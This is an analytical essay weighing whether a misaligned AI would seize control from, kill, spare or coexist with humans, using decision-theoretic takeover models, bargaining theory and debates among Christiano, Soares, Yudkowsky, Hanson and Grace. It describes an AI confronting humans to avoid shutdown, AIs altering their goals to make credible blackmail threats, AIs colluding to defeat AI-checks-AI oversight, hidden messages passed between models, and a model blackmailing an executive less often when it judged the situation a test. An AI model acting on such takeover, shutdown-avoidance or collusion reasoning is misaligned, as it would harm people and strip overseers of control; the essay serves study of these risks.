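An AI that expects humans to shut it down may try to take control first. Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that earns a reward of 1 in every period while it runs. In each period, humans permanently shut it down with probability *h*, unless it confronts them and takes control. Confronting them takes one period and subtracts *C* from the AI's reward, but it always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown. The discount factor *γ* measures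 the AI's patience. The AI values a reward one period away *γ* times as much as the same reward now.

Cooperating for as long as humans allow is worth 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *h*)) to the AI. Confronting them at once is worth *γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*. The AI does better to confront them only if *C* is less than *γ* / (1 − *γ*) minus the value of cooperating.

| Discount factor | Risk of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Value of confronting, before its cost | Highest cost worth paying |
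|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |

The patient AI in the first row would give up almost 49 periods of reward to remove a 1% risk. The impatient AI in the last row faces a far greater risk but wouldn't take over even if it had to give up nothing. Saklakov concludes that a capable, misaligned AI with a long enough time horizon will confront humans by default. But confrontation benefits the AI in only two of the six cases Saklakov works out. In the others, the AI is too impatient or would have to give up too much.

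Whether a given discount factor counts as patient depends on the length of a period. At 0.99 per year, a reward a century away keeps more than a third of its value, but at 0.99 per day, a reward one year away keeps less than 3%.

The conclusion also depends on a takeover always succeeding. If the patient AI had only an even chance of success, and failure meant being shut down, confronting humans would be worth at most 49.5 to it, slightly less than cooperating. The same is true if a takeover is certain to succeed but the AI has an independence of 0.5, and so earns half as much without human help. An AI that still needs people, or might lose to them, can therefore prefer to cooperate even if it is very patient and the takeover itself would cause it no losses.

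Saklakov models an aligned AI as one that would lose too much from confrontation to choose it. By definition, such an AI won't confront anyone, but the model doesn't specify how much an AI must care about humans before its losses would be that large.

Saklakov then lets humans respond by either trusting the AI or shutting it down before it acts. If they know that it would gain or break even by confronting them, they shut it down, so peace is stable only if confrontation would leave the AI worse off. But this analysis leaves out the possibility of a deal, the same omission Fearon objects to in simpler explanations of war.

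Suppose the patient AI would lose 10 by confronting humans, leaving it with 89. If humans reduced the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period, cooperating would be worth about 91, and the AI would prefer peace. Humans might accept this to avoid a takeover, but they too can have trouble making credible promises, since they would have to keep their word after the AI had given up its chance to act.

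### Early commitments and slower growth

Mohseni recommends binding AI to future terms while humans can still halt the transition. If humans wait, the AI will use its greater bargaining power to set those terms. But an early agreement has to hold later, when the AI may be able to outthink whoever enforces it. In the two-period example, breaking the promise would raise the AI's payoff from 75 to 95, so it would keep the promise only if it expected a penalty of more than 20. If its capability then rose from 100 to 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 200.

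Fearon suggests that a rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Goldstein similarly proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting AI systems' ability to improve one another. In the example with two years of resources, humans have no reason to attack as long as their chance of winning next year stays above 0.4. Limiting AI capabilities enough to keep it above 0.4 doesn't require a promise about how the AI will use its power, but someone has to enforce the limit.

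Slower growth also delays any benefits of more capable AI, and it may prevent a war without protecting humans' position. Humans' chance of winning a war could still fall from 0.7 to 0.2 in steps too small to be worth fighting over, and their share would shrink with each step.

### AIs whose reasoning people can inspect

An AI would find it harder to bluff about its strength or resolve if people could see how it reasons and what it plans to do. Goldstein recommends more research on interpreting AI systems, better tests of their military capabilities, and war games that involve them. There is some reason for caution about tests, since one model tried to blackmail an executive far less often when it had labelled the situation a test.

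Working out an agent's best plan can require an impractical amount of computation, and Saklakov cautions that checking whether the agent would gain from confrontation might too. These mathematical results concern the worst cases, however, and don't show that people couldn't check a particular AI, especially one designed to be easy to analyse.

Inspecting an AI also doesn't help the AI understand humans. An AI that didn't know whether humans would lose 0.1 or 0.4 by fighting would still be tempted to demand 0.9. Knowing an AI's motives doesn't solve the commitment problem either. In the example with two years of resources, humans attacked because they knew what the AI would do. Inspection can make a promise credible only if it shows that the AI would keep the promise after gaining the power to break it.

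### Could an AI change its goals to become trustworthy?

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI might meet that condition by changing its own goals so that it wanted to keep its promises. Omohundro's chess robot resists changes to its goal because they would usually lead it to win fewer games. But if nobody will cooperate with an AI while it has its present goals, changing those goals may be the best way to achieve them.

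Mohseni's example shows why an indifferent AI might turn itself into one that would keep its promise to humans. It gets 0.76 if humans halt the transition and 75 if they trust it to give them a quarter of the resources. Even judged by its original goal, becoming an AI that would keep this promise is worth almost a hundred times as much as being halted. After the change, its drive to protect its goals would benefit humans, because it would resist turning back into an AI that would break the promise.

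An AI given the goal of keeping its word would have to value that goal more than anything it could gain by breaking its promise. If it valued keeping its word as much as 30 units of output, it would resist the gain of 20 from breaking the promise, but not the gain of 200 available at a capability of 1,000. The value it placed on its promise would have to grow with its capability, or it would have to refuse to break the promise however large the gain. That may still be easier to achieve than an alignment of 0.998, since the AI would only have to care about keeping one agreement, not about human welfare in general.

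Humans would also need to be able to see the change. Otherwise an AI could do better by pretending to have changed, and humans would have no reason to trust one that really had. Miller and colleagues recognise that other agents must be able to observe an AI's goals at least partly. Researchers are still far from reliably reading a language model's goals.

An AI that can change its own goals, and show humans that it has, could also make credible threats. Suppose an AI has a 0.9 probability of winning a fight, and fighting would lose the AI 0.05 of what is at stake and humans 0.1. With its original goals, the AI would accept any share above 0.85. If it changed its goals so that it preferred fighting to any share below 0.95, and humans could see this, they would do better to give it 0.95 than to fight. Miller and colleagues expect AIs to have reasons to change their goals for blackmail as well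 as for cooperation, and they don't think their argument makes advanced AI any less dangerous. Before trusting an AI that had changed its goals, humans would need to know what else it had committed itself to.

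## Would an AI that gains nothing from humans leave them alone?

An AI that no longer needed anything from humans and had nothing to fear from them would have no reason to offer them a deal, but that doesn't mean it would kill them. People have no agreement with the animals in nearby woods, and on most days they don't harm them.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Bostrom tells a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant. He leaves out the ending, but it is hard to imagine one that is good for the sparrows. The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez thinks other animals make better comparisons. He argues that powerful species with different goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. Humans and bees both gain from pollination. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but it is easier for them to keep apart, and people hardly think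 about plankton.

Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AI might keep humans in case they proved useful later. If bees in 10,000 BC could have worried about humans, they would have been right that humans might one day be able to wipe them out, but wrong to expect it, because humans came to value pollination. Avoidance, in his account, works because desperate groups fight back, which makes finishing them off increasingly difficult. Neither consideration protects humans much if the AI expects nothing from them and has nothing to fear from them. How people fare under an indifferent AI then depends on what it wants. Brennan-Marquez accepts that an AI set on making the Earth a perfect sphere would probably destroy civilisation, while one that wanted to master Go might barely affect it.

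He still expects peace, because catastrophes make up a small share of all relations between species, and greater capability makes peaceful options easier as well as destructive ones. But that share depends on which relations are counted. Most pairs of species never meet, so the peace between them doesn't show what happens when two species want the same land. A count of living species also leaves out those that humans have already driven extinct. Humans occupy much of the land that an AI still confined to Earth could use, so a closer comparison is with animals that lived where people wanted farms, many of which lost their habitat.

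### Is a weak humanity worth attacking?

Weakness might protect people. If humans can't threaten an AI's position, killing them won't make it safer, and if the AI can easily make what it wants, robbing them won't make it much richer.

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, adds that a rational agent looks for the easiest way to reach its goal, which may not be the most violent one. He points out that wiping out mosquitoes would be very difficult and would damage the environment, whereas supplying them with stored blood from cattle or pigs would be fairly easy. If mosquitoes could promise to stop biting in return, people would accept even if they cared nothing for mosquitoes, but mosquitoes can't make agreements. Better technology would make both eradication and supplying blood easier, so Barnett asks anyone who predicts eradication to explain why it would get easier more quickly than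 supplying blood.

Opportunity cost is one possible explanation. An AI that leaves humans alone gives up whatever it could have made from the land and energy they use, and better technology increases the amount it gives up. The table uses invented figures in which technology makes both violence and peacekeeping require a hundredth of the resources they did before, and makes the resources humans use ten times more valuable to the AI.

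| | Early AI | Later AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wiping humans out | 1,000 | 10 |
| Cost of keeping the peace | 10 | 0.1 |
| Value to the AI of the resources humans use | 50 | 500 |
| Total cost of leaving humans alone | 60 | 500.1 |

The early AI saves 940 by leaving humans alone, while the later one saves about 490 by wiping them out. This reversal depends on the AI having a use for what humans hold. Barnett's argument works much better for an AI with modest wants than for one with an insatiable goal. The mosquitoes could also offer to stop biting, whereas humans who can neither help nor hurt an AI have nothing comparable to offer.

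### How cheap would kindness be?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI says he expects an AI that is completely indifferent to people to kill them. It could take the energy in living things as well as the far greater energy in the Sun. Soares recalls, without rechecking, that burning the living matter on a square metre of Earth would release about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Humans might also build another superintelligence, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to watch them well enough to prevent this.

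An AI would gain very little by taking the energy in living things. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so ten days' worth is about a hundred-billionth of the Sun's yearly output. In a reply beneath the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the same kind of estimate for everything an AI could gain by killing humans, and guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation would need well under a trillionth of its resources to guard against humans.

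The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is about $100 and a billionth about $100,000. People spend far more than that on protecting wildlife. Christiano thinks an AI could easily have some comparable concern for the civilisation that created it, since minds seem to pick up their preferences in messy ways. He could understand an estimate of this chance as low as 50%, but not 10%.

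Mohseni's result that a very capable AI must be almost perfectly aligned with humans seems to contradict this, but much of the difference comes from how large a share of resources humans need. At a capability of 1,000, the minimum alignment is 0.9975 if humans need a quarter of all resources, but only about 0.0000016 if they need a billionth. Even if they need only a billionth, the minimum rises to 0.61 at a capability of a billion. Leaving humans that share is a small sacrifice only if the AI doesn't value what it could do with those resources too highly compared with human welfare.

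Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objects that an AI would need a motive to give up even a tiny amount of resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that an AI that had enclosed the Sun would lose 0.000000045% of the Sun's energy by letting the Earth have its usual sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault would not send $77 to a stranger who asked. Nor would he pay a stranger $77 for a biscuit, even if he valued it at more than that, because he could buy one for less elsewhere.

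Arnault's refusal is only limited evidence of how an AI would act. He has to refuse almost everyone because giving $77 each to 2.2 billion people would use up his whole fortune, whereas an AI might have only one inhabited planet to spare. Many rich people also give away much more than a billionth of their wealth, but they give it to causes they care about. Yudkowsky is right that a sum being small is not a reason to give it away.

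An AI might instead spare humans for selfish reasons. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of the future could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward those that treated people kindly. An AI that seemed to have won then couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance of this, and the reward was a hundredth of the universe, sparing humans would be worth a hundred-millionth of the universe to it on average, ten times the most Christiano thinks it could gain by killing them. The argument fails if the AI can tell that it isn't in a simulation, or thinks a simulator is equally likely to reward cruelty. Soares finds such ideas fairly implausible but doesn't rule them out.

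Even a mild preference for a world without people could also be dangerous, because an AI could act on it with very little effort. An AI that liked people might not spare them either. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved version and discard the originals. People who wanted to preserve nature might similarly change it a great deal, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering.

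### Deaths that no one intended

Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people. He thinks an indifferent AI killing people for resources is a less likely cause than several others, especially conflict between powerful AIs.

He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow an AI's industrial growth by about a month. For an AI with a billion years ahead of it, that is less than a ten-billionth of its future. But if two AIs are competing and each doubles its industry every month, the one that loses a month to protect the air and water ends up half the size of its rival, which could decide a war. Both might then ruin the climate, or overheat the planet with waste heat, even if both would prefer to keep people alive.

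Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, regard such by-products as the most important concern about a superintelligence's goals. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humans to ants whose anthill is flooded for a hydroelectric project by an engineer who has nothing against ants.

Kindness to humans would also take a much larger share of an AI's resources early on. Farming uses about a third of the world's land, which is a trivial share of the universe but a large part of what an AI has before it leaves Earth. An AI that was still fairly weak might also threaten people to make them back down, and carry out the threat, or kill them because it had no reliable way to contain them. The estimates of a billionth and a trillionth are therefore most relevant to an AI that has already won. But an AI at this early stage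 probably still needs people or has something to fear from them, so they may also have more leverage then.

Soares thinks a single AI could quickly become too strong to challenge, so he doesn't expect long fights over resources. That would reduce the danger from races between AIs but leave people entirely dependent on that AI's goals. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to about 20%, with perhaps a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. He called the original figures extremely rough.

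### Would a superintelligence discover that killing is wrong?

An AI that valued people for their own sake might spare them even when doing so hindered its other goals. Some philosophers hope that intelligence itself would lead to such care. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so an intelligent AI would not necessarily care about people.

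The main argument for the thesis is that reasoning about means works the same way whatever the end. If Omohundro's chess robot became a thousand times better at reasoning, it would find better ways to win at chess. It might discover that a plan would fail or that two of its aims conflicted, but nothing it learned about winning would give it a reason to want anything else. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it allows for a kind superintelligence as well as an indifferent one.

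On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan quotes a summary of the thesis. It includes the claim that "moral internalism is false", which means that someone could sincerely judge an act to be wrong and still have no motivation to avoid it. Caplan agrees that AIs would not be automatically nice, but he finds the rest of the summary too full of jargon to be sure whether he accepts it.

On the opposing view, which Rendall and colleagues trace to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a superintelligence might pursue the values humans would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. One could defend this view by supposing that moral truths exist and that a superintelligence would discover them and act on them. To protect humans, those truths would also have to favour letting them live. Someone who gave each of these four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would be only 41%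 confident of the conclusion.

Philosophers disagree about whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral beliefs. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if they did, a superintelligence might know what was right and not do it. Internalists can reply that moral arguments do change people's behaviour, as when some give up meat after reading about farms. But such arguments usually appeal to a concern about suffering that the reader already has and that an AI might lack. Even an AI that did what was right might not leave humans alone, since the true morality might put Eckerström Liedholm's tiny marine animals ahead of humans.

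Soares would be glad to see a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand. But he argues that minds don't automatically have such cosmopolitan values, because wanting others to get what they want is something humans happen to value. In his parable, human travellers meet the drones of an Ant Queen. The Queen would like to kill the humans for their resources, and trades with them only because they are too strong. When the humans ask whether all sentient beings naturally respect one another, the drones answer that this is a human peculiarity.

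Soares also doesn't think an AI with complicated goals would necessarily create anything worthwhile. He imagines one that fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, all different, with nobody there to enjoy them. The AI burns every living thing to power the shows, which satisfy drives it picked up in training.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what could happen, and both stories illustrate it. They are weaker evidence about what will happen, because people will train AIs, whereas an Ant Queen has never learned from human writing. Language models have learned from it, and some show concern for others in tests, though some also resort to blackmail. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. It would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid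 harming those it found. Such respect is less demanding than love and might be easier to learn, since most people treat strangers this way.

### Would an AI find people interesting?

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, is the best-known advocate of curiosity as a safeguard. On this view, an AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would keep humans because they make the world more interesting. Curiosity has one advantage over trade, because people would only need to be hard to predict, not useful.

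Scientists who are fascinated by mice still keep them in cages and dissect them. A researcher's interests can match those of the subjects, as when a zoologist wants to see how animals behave undisturbed, but research can also require experiments that nobody would volunteer for. The journalist Damian Reilly imagines a gentler outcome, in which an AI finds people entertaining, much as his children enjoy watching their hamster roll round the sitting room in a plastic ball. The hamster is safe in the ball but can't choose when to get out.

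An AI that kept humans out of curiosity also wouldn't need many of them. One reply to *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, which asks future AIs to preserve humanity, points out that nobody needs a billion three-toed sloths to keep an example of the species, since a few thousand are enough. If an AI kept 8,000 humans for study, it would keep one in a million of those alive today. The same objection applies to Brennan-Marquez's suggestion that an AI might keep people in case they became useful.

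An AI that was curious about whole societies might want more than a few thousand people, since it couldn't learn much about cities or religions from so few. It might also want them to live freely, because captivity would change what it was trying to observe. But it could lose interest once it could predict people well enough, and it might prefer to study detailed simulations or creatures of its own design. Curiosity would reliably protect people only if the AI valued their continuing to live as they choose, which would mean it already cared about them.

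### Disputes about goals and disputes about costs

Some of these disagreements are about what an AI would want, and others are about how much it would have to give up to live alongside people. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction. He separates an AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover from its attitudes to the outcome and to what it would have to do to achieve it. The next table shows why it helps to separate what an AI wants from what it would give up. It assumes that killing humans would take no resources, and it gives both the AI's gain from killing them and the value it places on sparing them as shares of everything it could own.

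| Situation | Gain from killing humans | Value placed on sparing them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has already won and is indifferent | One billionth | None | It kills them |
| The AI has already won and cares slightly | One billionth | One millionth | It spares them |
| The AI is racing a rival and cares slightly | One tenth | One millionth | It kills them |
| The AI is racing a rival and cares a great deal | One tenth | One half | It spares them |

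Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that a victorious AI would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth its sunlight. They disagree about whether it would have any motive to do so, and this disagreement separates the first two rows of the table. Christiano and Soares also disagree about the drawbacks, for the AI, of leaving humans alone. If a single AI wins quickly, as Soares expects, the situation in the third row may never arise, while Christiano considers it the most likely way for people to die after a takeover. Barnett's mosquito example concerns only these drawbacks, and the dispute about moral truths concerns only the AI's goals.

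An AI with a firm prohibition against killing doesn't fit the table, because it would refuse to kill no matter what it stood to gain. Carlsmith thinks such prohibitions could matter a great deal to whether an AI would try to take over. They would work even in a race, though they might not cover deaths the AI caused only as a side effect.

Engineers could reduce some of the uncertainty about how much an AI would give up by leaving humans alone, for instance by working out how much more slowly factories could multiply if they had to keep the air breathable. Uncertainty about an AI's goals is harder to reduce, since researchers would have to learn what training does to systems far more capable than today's. But people can reduce how much an AI would give up without knowing its goals. If developers and governments kept rival AIs from racing one another, even an AI that cared only slightly about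 humans could leave them alone without falling behind, though one that didn't care at all would still have no reason to.

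## Can law keep the peace between humans and AIs that want different things?

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still leave them and their property alone if other AIs would punish it for robbing people. Similarly, few of us know what our neighbours ultimately want from life, and we rarely need to, because the same laws against theft and violence apply to everyone. The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans should aim for a similar arrangement with AIs, and that a law both sides accept matters more than agreement about values.

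### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson asks people to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want somewhere that needed their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept robbery and murder in check. They would hardly pick a place because its inhabitants were sickly and stupid or gave agreeable answers to a survey about values. Yet when he asked his students what kind of robots they would like, most wanted weak ones that were easy to kill and had no values of their own.

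While AIs are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson compares them to immigrants, who make better partners if they are able and law-abiding. Once AIs are vastly more capable, he compares people to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have no skills to sell, so they depend on the locals to respect their property. He thinks that if AIs used the same law with humans as among themselves, people could live comfortably on income from what they owned, though they would no longer play a central role.

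He concedes that immigrants' values matter if the immigrants might vote to overturn the law or become unhappy enough to revolt. These exceptions matter a lot for AI, since AIs that ran the economy might also come to write the laws. Mohseni adds that an AI needs few resources to satisfy people who care only about consumption, but that people who also want to be able to correct the AI need one that cares enough to accept correction. Most people who retire abroad lack this kind of control over their host government because they can't vote there.

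In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned that humans could not expect to survive in the long run under an AI that was merely neutral about their existence. Hanson finds in this warning only the usual reasons for fearing foreigners. Our ancestors feared strangers because they could keep the peace only with people they knew, but trade, contracts and treaties have since made peace possible between people who are very different. War and theft remain dangers, but he thinks preventing them depends more on making commitments and monitoring important acts than on being alike.

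People may also fear that richer newcomers will outbid them, and this problem is worse when both groups want the same things, such as homes by the sea. Suppose AI makes the economy 1,000 times larger and humans own 1% of it. Humans are then ten times richer than when they owned everything. But if the price of coastal land rises as fast as the economy, their income buys only a hundredth as much of that land as before. People who already own a house by the sea can stay if the law holds, but renters will probably have to move. Hanson recommends modest savings now and secure property rights later, which is less help to people who can't save.

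### When would robbing humans pay?

The researcher Katja Grace at first doubted that law could protect people from far more powerful AIs. She changed her mind somewhat after working out why law holds among humans.

Grace starts with one powerful AI and one human. Suppose the human's property is worth 100 to the AI and taking it would cost 20, while leaving it with its owner and trading with them would gain the AI 30. Robbery would then gain the AI 80, which is 50 more than trade. Once AIs can do the owner's work cheaply, the gain from trade falls towards zero and the gap widens. Grace thinks this might happen soon after AIs overtake humans.

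But there may be many AIs, and then a thief has to consider how the others will respond. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes until a stronger one forms, and the fighting harms everyone. Law can prevent this because the members of a very large group commit in advance to take the victim's side in any smaller conflict. If the group has an even chance of catching the thief and would fine it 200, robbery costs the thief another 100 on average and is no longer profitable.

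Agents who together hold most of the power could still agree to rob a minority. Grace gives two reasons why this is rare, neither of which depends on human nature. One is that a conspiracy has to recruit a majority without anyone reporting it. If each agent approached has a 1% chance of informing, a plot that needs three recruits will stay secret 97% of the time, but one that needs 300 will stay secret only about 5% of the time. If the recruits have little loyalty to the law and each has only a 0.1% chance of informing, the plot with 300 recruits would stay secret about 74% of the time.

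The other reason is that robbing one minority makes it easier to rob the next. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs own 100 units each, and humans own 10 units between them. Each AI would gain 1 unit by robbing the humans. If the theft also raised an AI's chance of later losing everything by about one percentage point, that AI would have been better off leaving the humans alone. This would not deter an AI that was sure of always being among the robbers, but Grace points out that the robbers need a majority, and many AIs might not be sure of that.

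These reasons may not fully explain why law holds today, since people also feel compassion for one another. Nobody conspires to rob the left-handed, perhaps because most people wouldn't want to. Grace therefore looks at groups that many people would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She thinks law usually protects even them to some extent, though she says she has not studied this extensively. Conformity could either support the law or undermine it, because it keeps people loyal to the law until enough others have abandoned it.

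Grace's argument depends most on two conditions. First, power must be spread widely enough that no AI or small group of AIs can defeat everyone else. Humans can be weak as long as many powerful AIs uphold the law. Second, there must be no obvious line between those the law protects and those it could stop protecting. If everyone can see who the humans are, each AI can expect the others to join in robbing them and then stop, so it no longer has to fear being robbed next.

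Grace and Hanson therefore both recommend mixing humans and AIs under the same institutions. Hanson wants them to live intermingled, so that many alliances include both. Grace would welcome a wide range of robots and combinations of robot and human, because they would blur the distinction between the two groups, and thinks it would be terrible to give the groups separate legal systems. Goldstein's suggestion that AIs might have their own territory would instead keep them apart. A border could help limit a war once one had started, but it would also make the division between humans and AIs obvious to everyone.

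Human law draws such a line around our own species. People rely on property law every day while treating pigs as property, and few worry that this will lead others to treat them the same way. But the law also protects infants and people too ill to work, so protection doesn't have to be limited to those who can enforce the law or have something to trade.

### Many agents and no common goal

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, make a broader case for living with AIs that want different things. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because it solves problems no individual could, yet it has no goal of its own. A baker and a shoemaker who disagree about religion can still trade, and each ends up better off by their own standards. As voluntary dealings replace coercion, society tends,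 imperfectly, to change in ways that benefit some people and harm nobody.

Anyone trying to give a single all-powerful AI the right goal would have to settle moral questions that philosophers have disputed for thousands of years. Peterson and colleagues would rather have many AIs serving different people and purposes, with none able to dominate. They compare this to the United States Constitution, whose framers set institutions against one another to prevent tyranny instead of trying to define the ideal outcome. They admit that the task is harder with AI, because the framers could draw on long experience of human nature.

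The scheme also needs secure computers, since an AI that can break into any computer doesn't have to bargain with the computer's owner. Peterson and colleagues are fairly optimistic about formal proofs of security. The core of an operating system called seL4 has one, and a sound proof holds however clever the attacker is. But the seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as designed. They also think even a 3% overhead is enough to stop most developers from adopting a security measure.

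The three also wrote a book, *Gaming the Future*, which Duettmann updated in 2024. In the book's chapter on AI, Foresight Institute argues that an AI's drives to survive and acquire resources do no harm if it can satisfy them only through voluntary dealings. It adds that a small player has a reason to uphold this framework, because it gains from what all the others can do. It concedes that this may fail if one player becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. According to Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, the arrangement will last if future intelligences expect to gain more by using it than by trying to overthrow it.

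### A share of outer space

Voluntary exchange does little for people who have nothing to offer. Peterson and colleagues expect human skills to lose most or all of their economic value once AI surpasses them, while the returns on capital become enormous. Many people own no capital. The proposed solution is to give everyone alive on a chosen day an equal share of all the unclaimed resources in space, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler published in 1986 under the name Inheritance Day.

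People could trade these rights. The plan would take nothing from present owners, so Peterson and colleagues expect less opposition to it than to redistribution. It would also avoid a wasteful race to occupy territory first. Peterson and colleagues would release some of the property at once and hold most of it in trust, because nobody has experience managing such assets. One model is Poland's move away from communism, when 27 million people received vouchers for funds that held shares in former state companies. Nobody has yet worked out how to measure an equal share of space.

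The plan makes most sense while human labour still has value, because people who can refuse to work are in a better position to insist on new property rights. But a legal claim to an asteroid is worth something only if those who can reach the asteroid respect the claim.

Great wealth would also make humans more tempting to rob. In the example with ten AIs, suppose that humans own 10,000 units instead of 10. Each AI could then gain 1,000 by joining a robbery, ten times what it already has. It would be deterred only if joining carried more than a 90% chance of later losing everything. If humans claimed a thousandth as much, they would again have 10 units and hardly be worth robbing. The investor Jaan Tallinn has calculated that one galaxy out of 100 billion would provide 50 star systems for every person alive. Humans could therefore leave the AIs almost all of the universe and still be rich.

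### Would AIs let humans into their deals?

Peter McCluskey, in a post on his blog Bayesian Investor written mainly in reply to Foresight, expects AIs to cooperate better with one another than with people. They might exchange parts of their neural representations instead of putting thoughts into words, and negotiate in seconds what takes people days. They might also become reluctant to make contracts with a human who once missed a deadline by five seconds.

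Constitutional checks work partly because politicians can collude only to a limited extent. If AIs colluded easily, they might restrain one another but treat humans as an unchecked government would. McCluskey compares people in this position to pet cats, which have no say when vets and owners arrange to spay them. He also imagines a kindergarten class that wants more biscuits. The children could organise, but they have one year to learn how teachers behave, while teachers can draw on a century of experience with children.

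The Amish, a Christian group that keeps apart from much of modern life, are a more hopeful case. They cooperate very well in some ways, such as negotiating lower medical fees by promising not to sue. Doctors believe the promise because any member who starts a lawsuit has to leave the community. But the Amish have given up professional leaders and groups of more than a few hundred people, which makes it harder to protect their way of life from the surrounding society. They are thriving in North America but could not keep their culture going in Europe, so McCluskey considers their position fairly precarious.

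The Amish also show how hard it is to define "voluntary". Some communities object to the bright orange safety triangles that governments require on their buggies. Whether this requirement is coercion seems to depend on whether a road is someone's property or belongs to everyone. Waste heat from AI's computers raises the same question on a larger scale, because nobody has decided whether warming someone's planet counts as dealing with them against their will. *Iterate the Game* accepts that people define "voluntary" by negotiation, but that leaves open who will be strong enough to negotiate when the question arises.

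McCluskey's doubts also apply to Grace's argument about precedent. People may do best with simple rules that apply to everyone because they are bad at agreeing on complicated ones. AIs that were better at agreeing on complicated rules could write a precise exception, such as one that allows robbing humans but nobody else, and trust one another not to extend it.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and predicts that they will cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He argues that they could check one another's promises by reasoning about each other's code, which humans can't do reliably. He also thinks this would defeat attempts to have one AI check another's work, since the two could agree to approve a dangerous design and share the benefits.

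A small example shows why being able to check promises matters so much. Suppose two AIs and humanity are dividing one unit of resources, and any two of them can overrule the third. The first AI offers the second 0.5, and humans offer the second 0.6. If the second AI is certain the first will keep its promise but thinks humans have only a 70% chance of keeping theirs, the human offer is worth 0.42 to it. It will choose the other AI, and humans will end up with nothing even if neither AI dislikes them. If it were 90% sure of the humans, their offer would be worth 0.54, and it would choose them instead.

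*A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs can read each other's code. It describes a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations against each other. The nations hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they talk to each other far more often and easily, so they see through the tribe's schemes and settle matters between themselves. Similarly, European powers divided much of Africa among themselves while remaining bitter rivals.

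One commenter replies that colonisers also fought one another, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, probably in part because of which colonisers each had sided with. The commenter also expects AIs that care somewhat about humans to form a natural coalition with them. Such a coalition could help a great deal, but peace would again depend on the AIs' values, which Hanson hoped to avoid.

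There is already some evidence that AIs can communicate in ways people miss. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI secret bad news about Microsoft and told it that it could discuss the weather but not the news. When asked about investing in the company, the AI wrote about clouds on the horizon, and another AI worked out what it meant. The supposedly isolated agents that attacked Hugging Face also coordinated, but they all came from one company and were taking the same test, so the incident is weak evidence about AIs whose goals conflict.

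McCluskey doubts that AIs will soon merge their interests as completely as Yudkowsky expects. Their values may not exist as explicit code that others can read, and an AI could lie about which code it is running. He sees some promise in Drexler's methods for preventing collusion, such as using many competing AIs to propose and criticise answers, keeping them from remembering earlier tasks, and telling each one only what it needs to know. McCluskey thinks these methods have a 50% chance of giving people enough time to find a more stable solution with AIs' help. But he doesn't expect ordinary developers to accept the added cost unless many people are worried about collusion.

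### Who would enforce the law?

Mohseni accepts that institutions can protect a weak party by penalizing those who harm it, but the penalty has to be large enough. Suppose humans need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before AI, and an AI that doesn't care about them can produce 90% of its output without their help. Losing that help would reduce its output by only 10%, so the law must threaten it with the loss of at least another 15%. Like any threat humans make, this penalty would have to grow with the AI's capability, and human police and courts would struggle to keep up. Trade would not make up the difference, and even a co-author of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which proposes legal rights for AIs, accepts that trade might stop benefiting both sides.

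If humans lost all leverage over AIs, something else would have to enforce the law. Mohseni thinks the enforcer could only be another AI, in which case it would matter whether that AI cared about humans, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Either way, people would still depend on alignment, which they had hoped law would make unnecessary.

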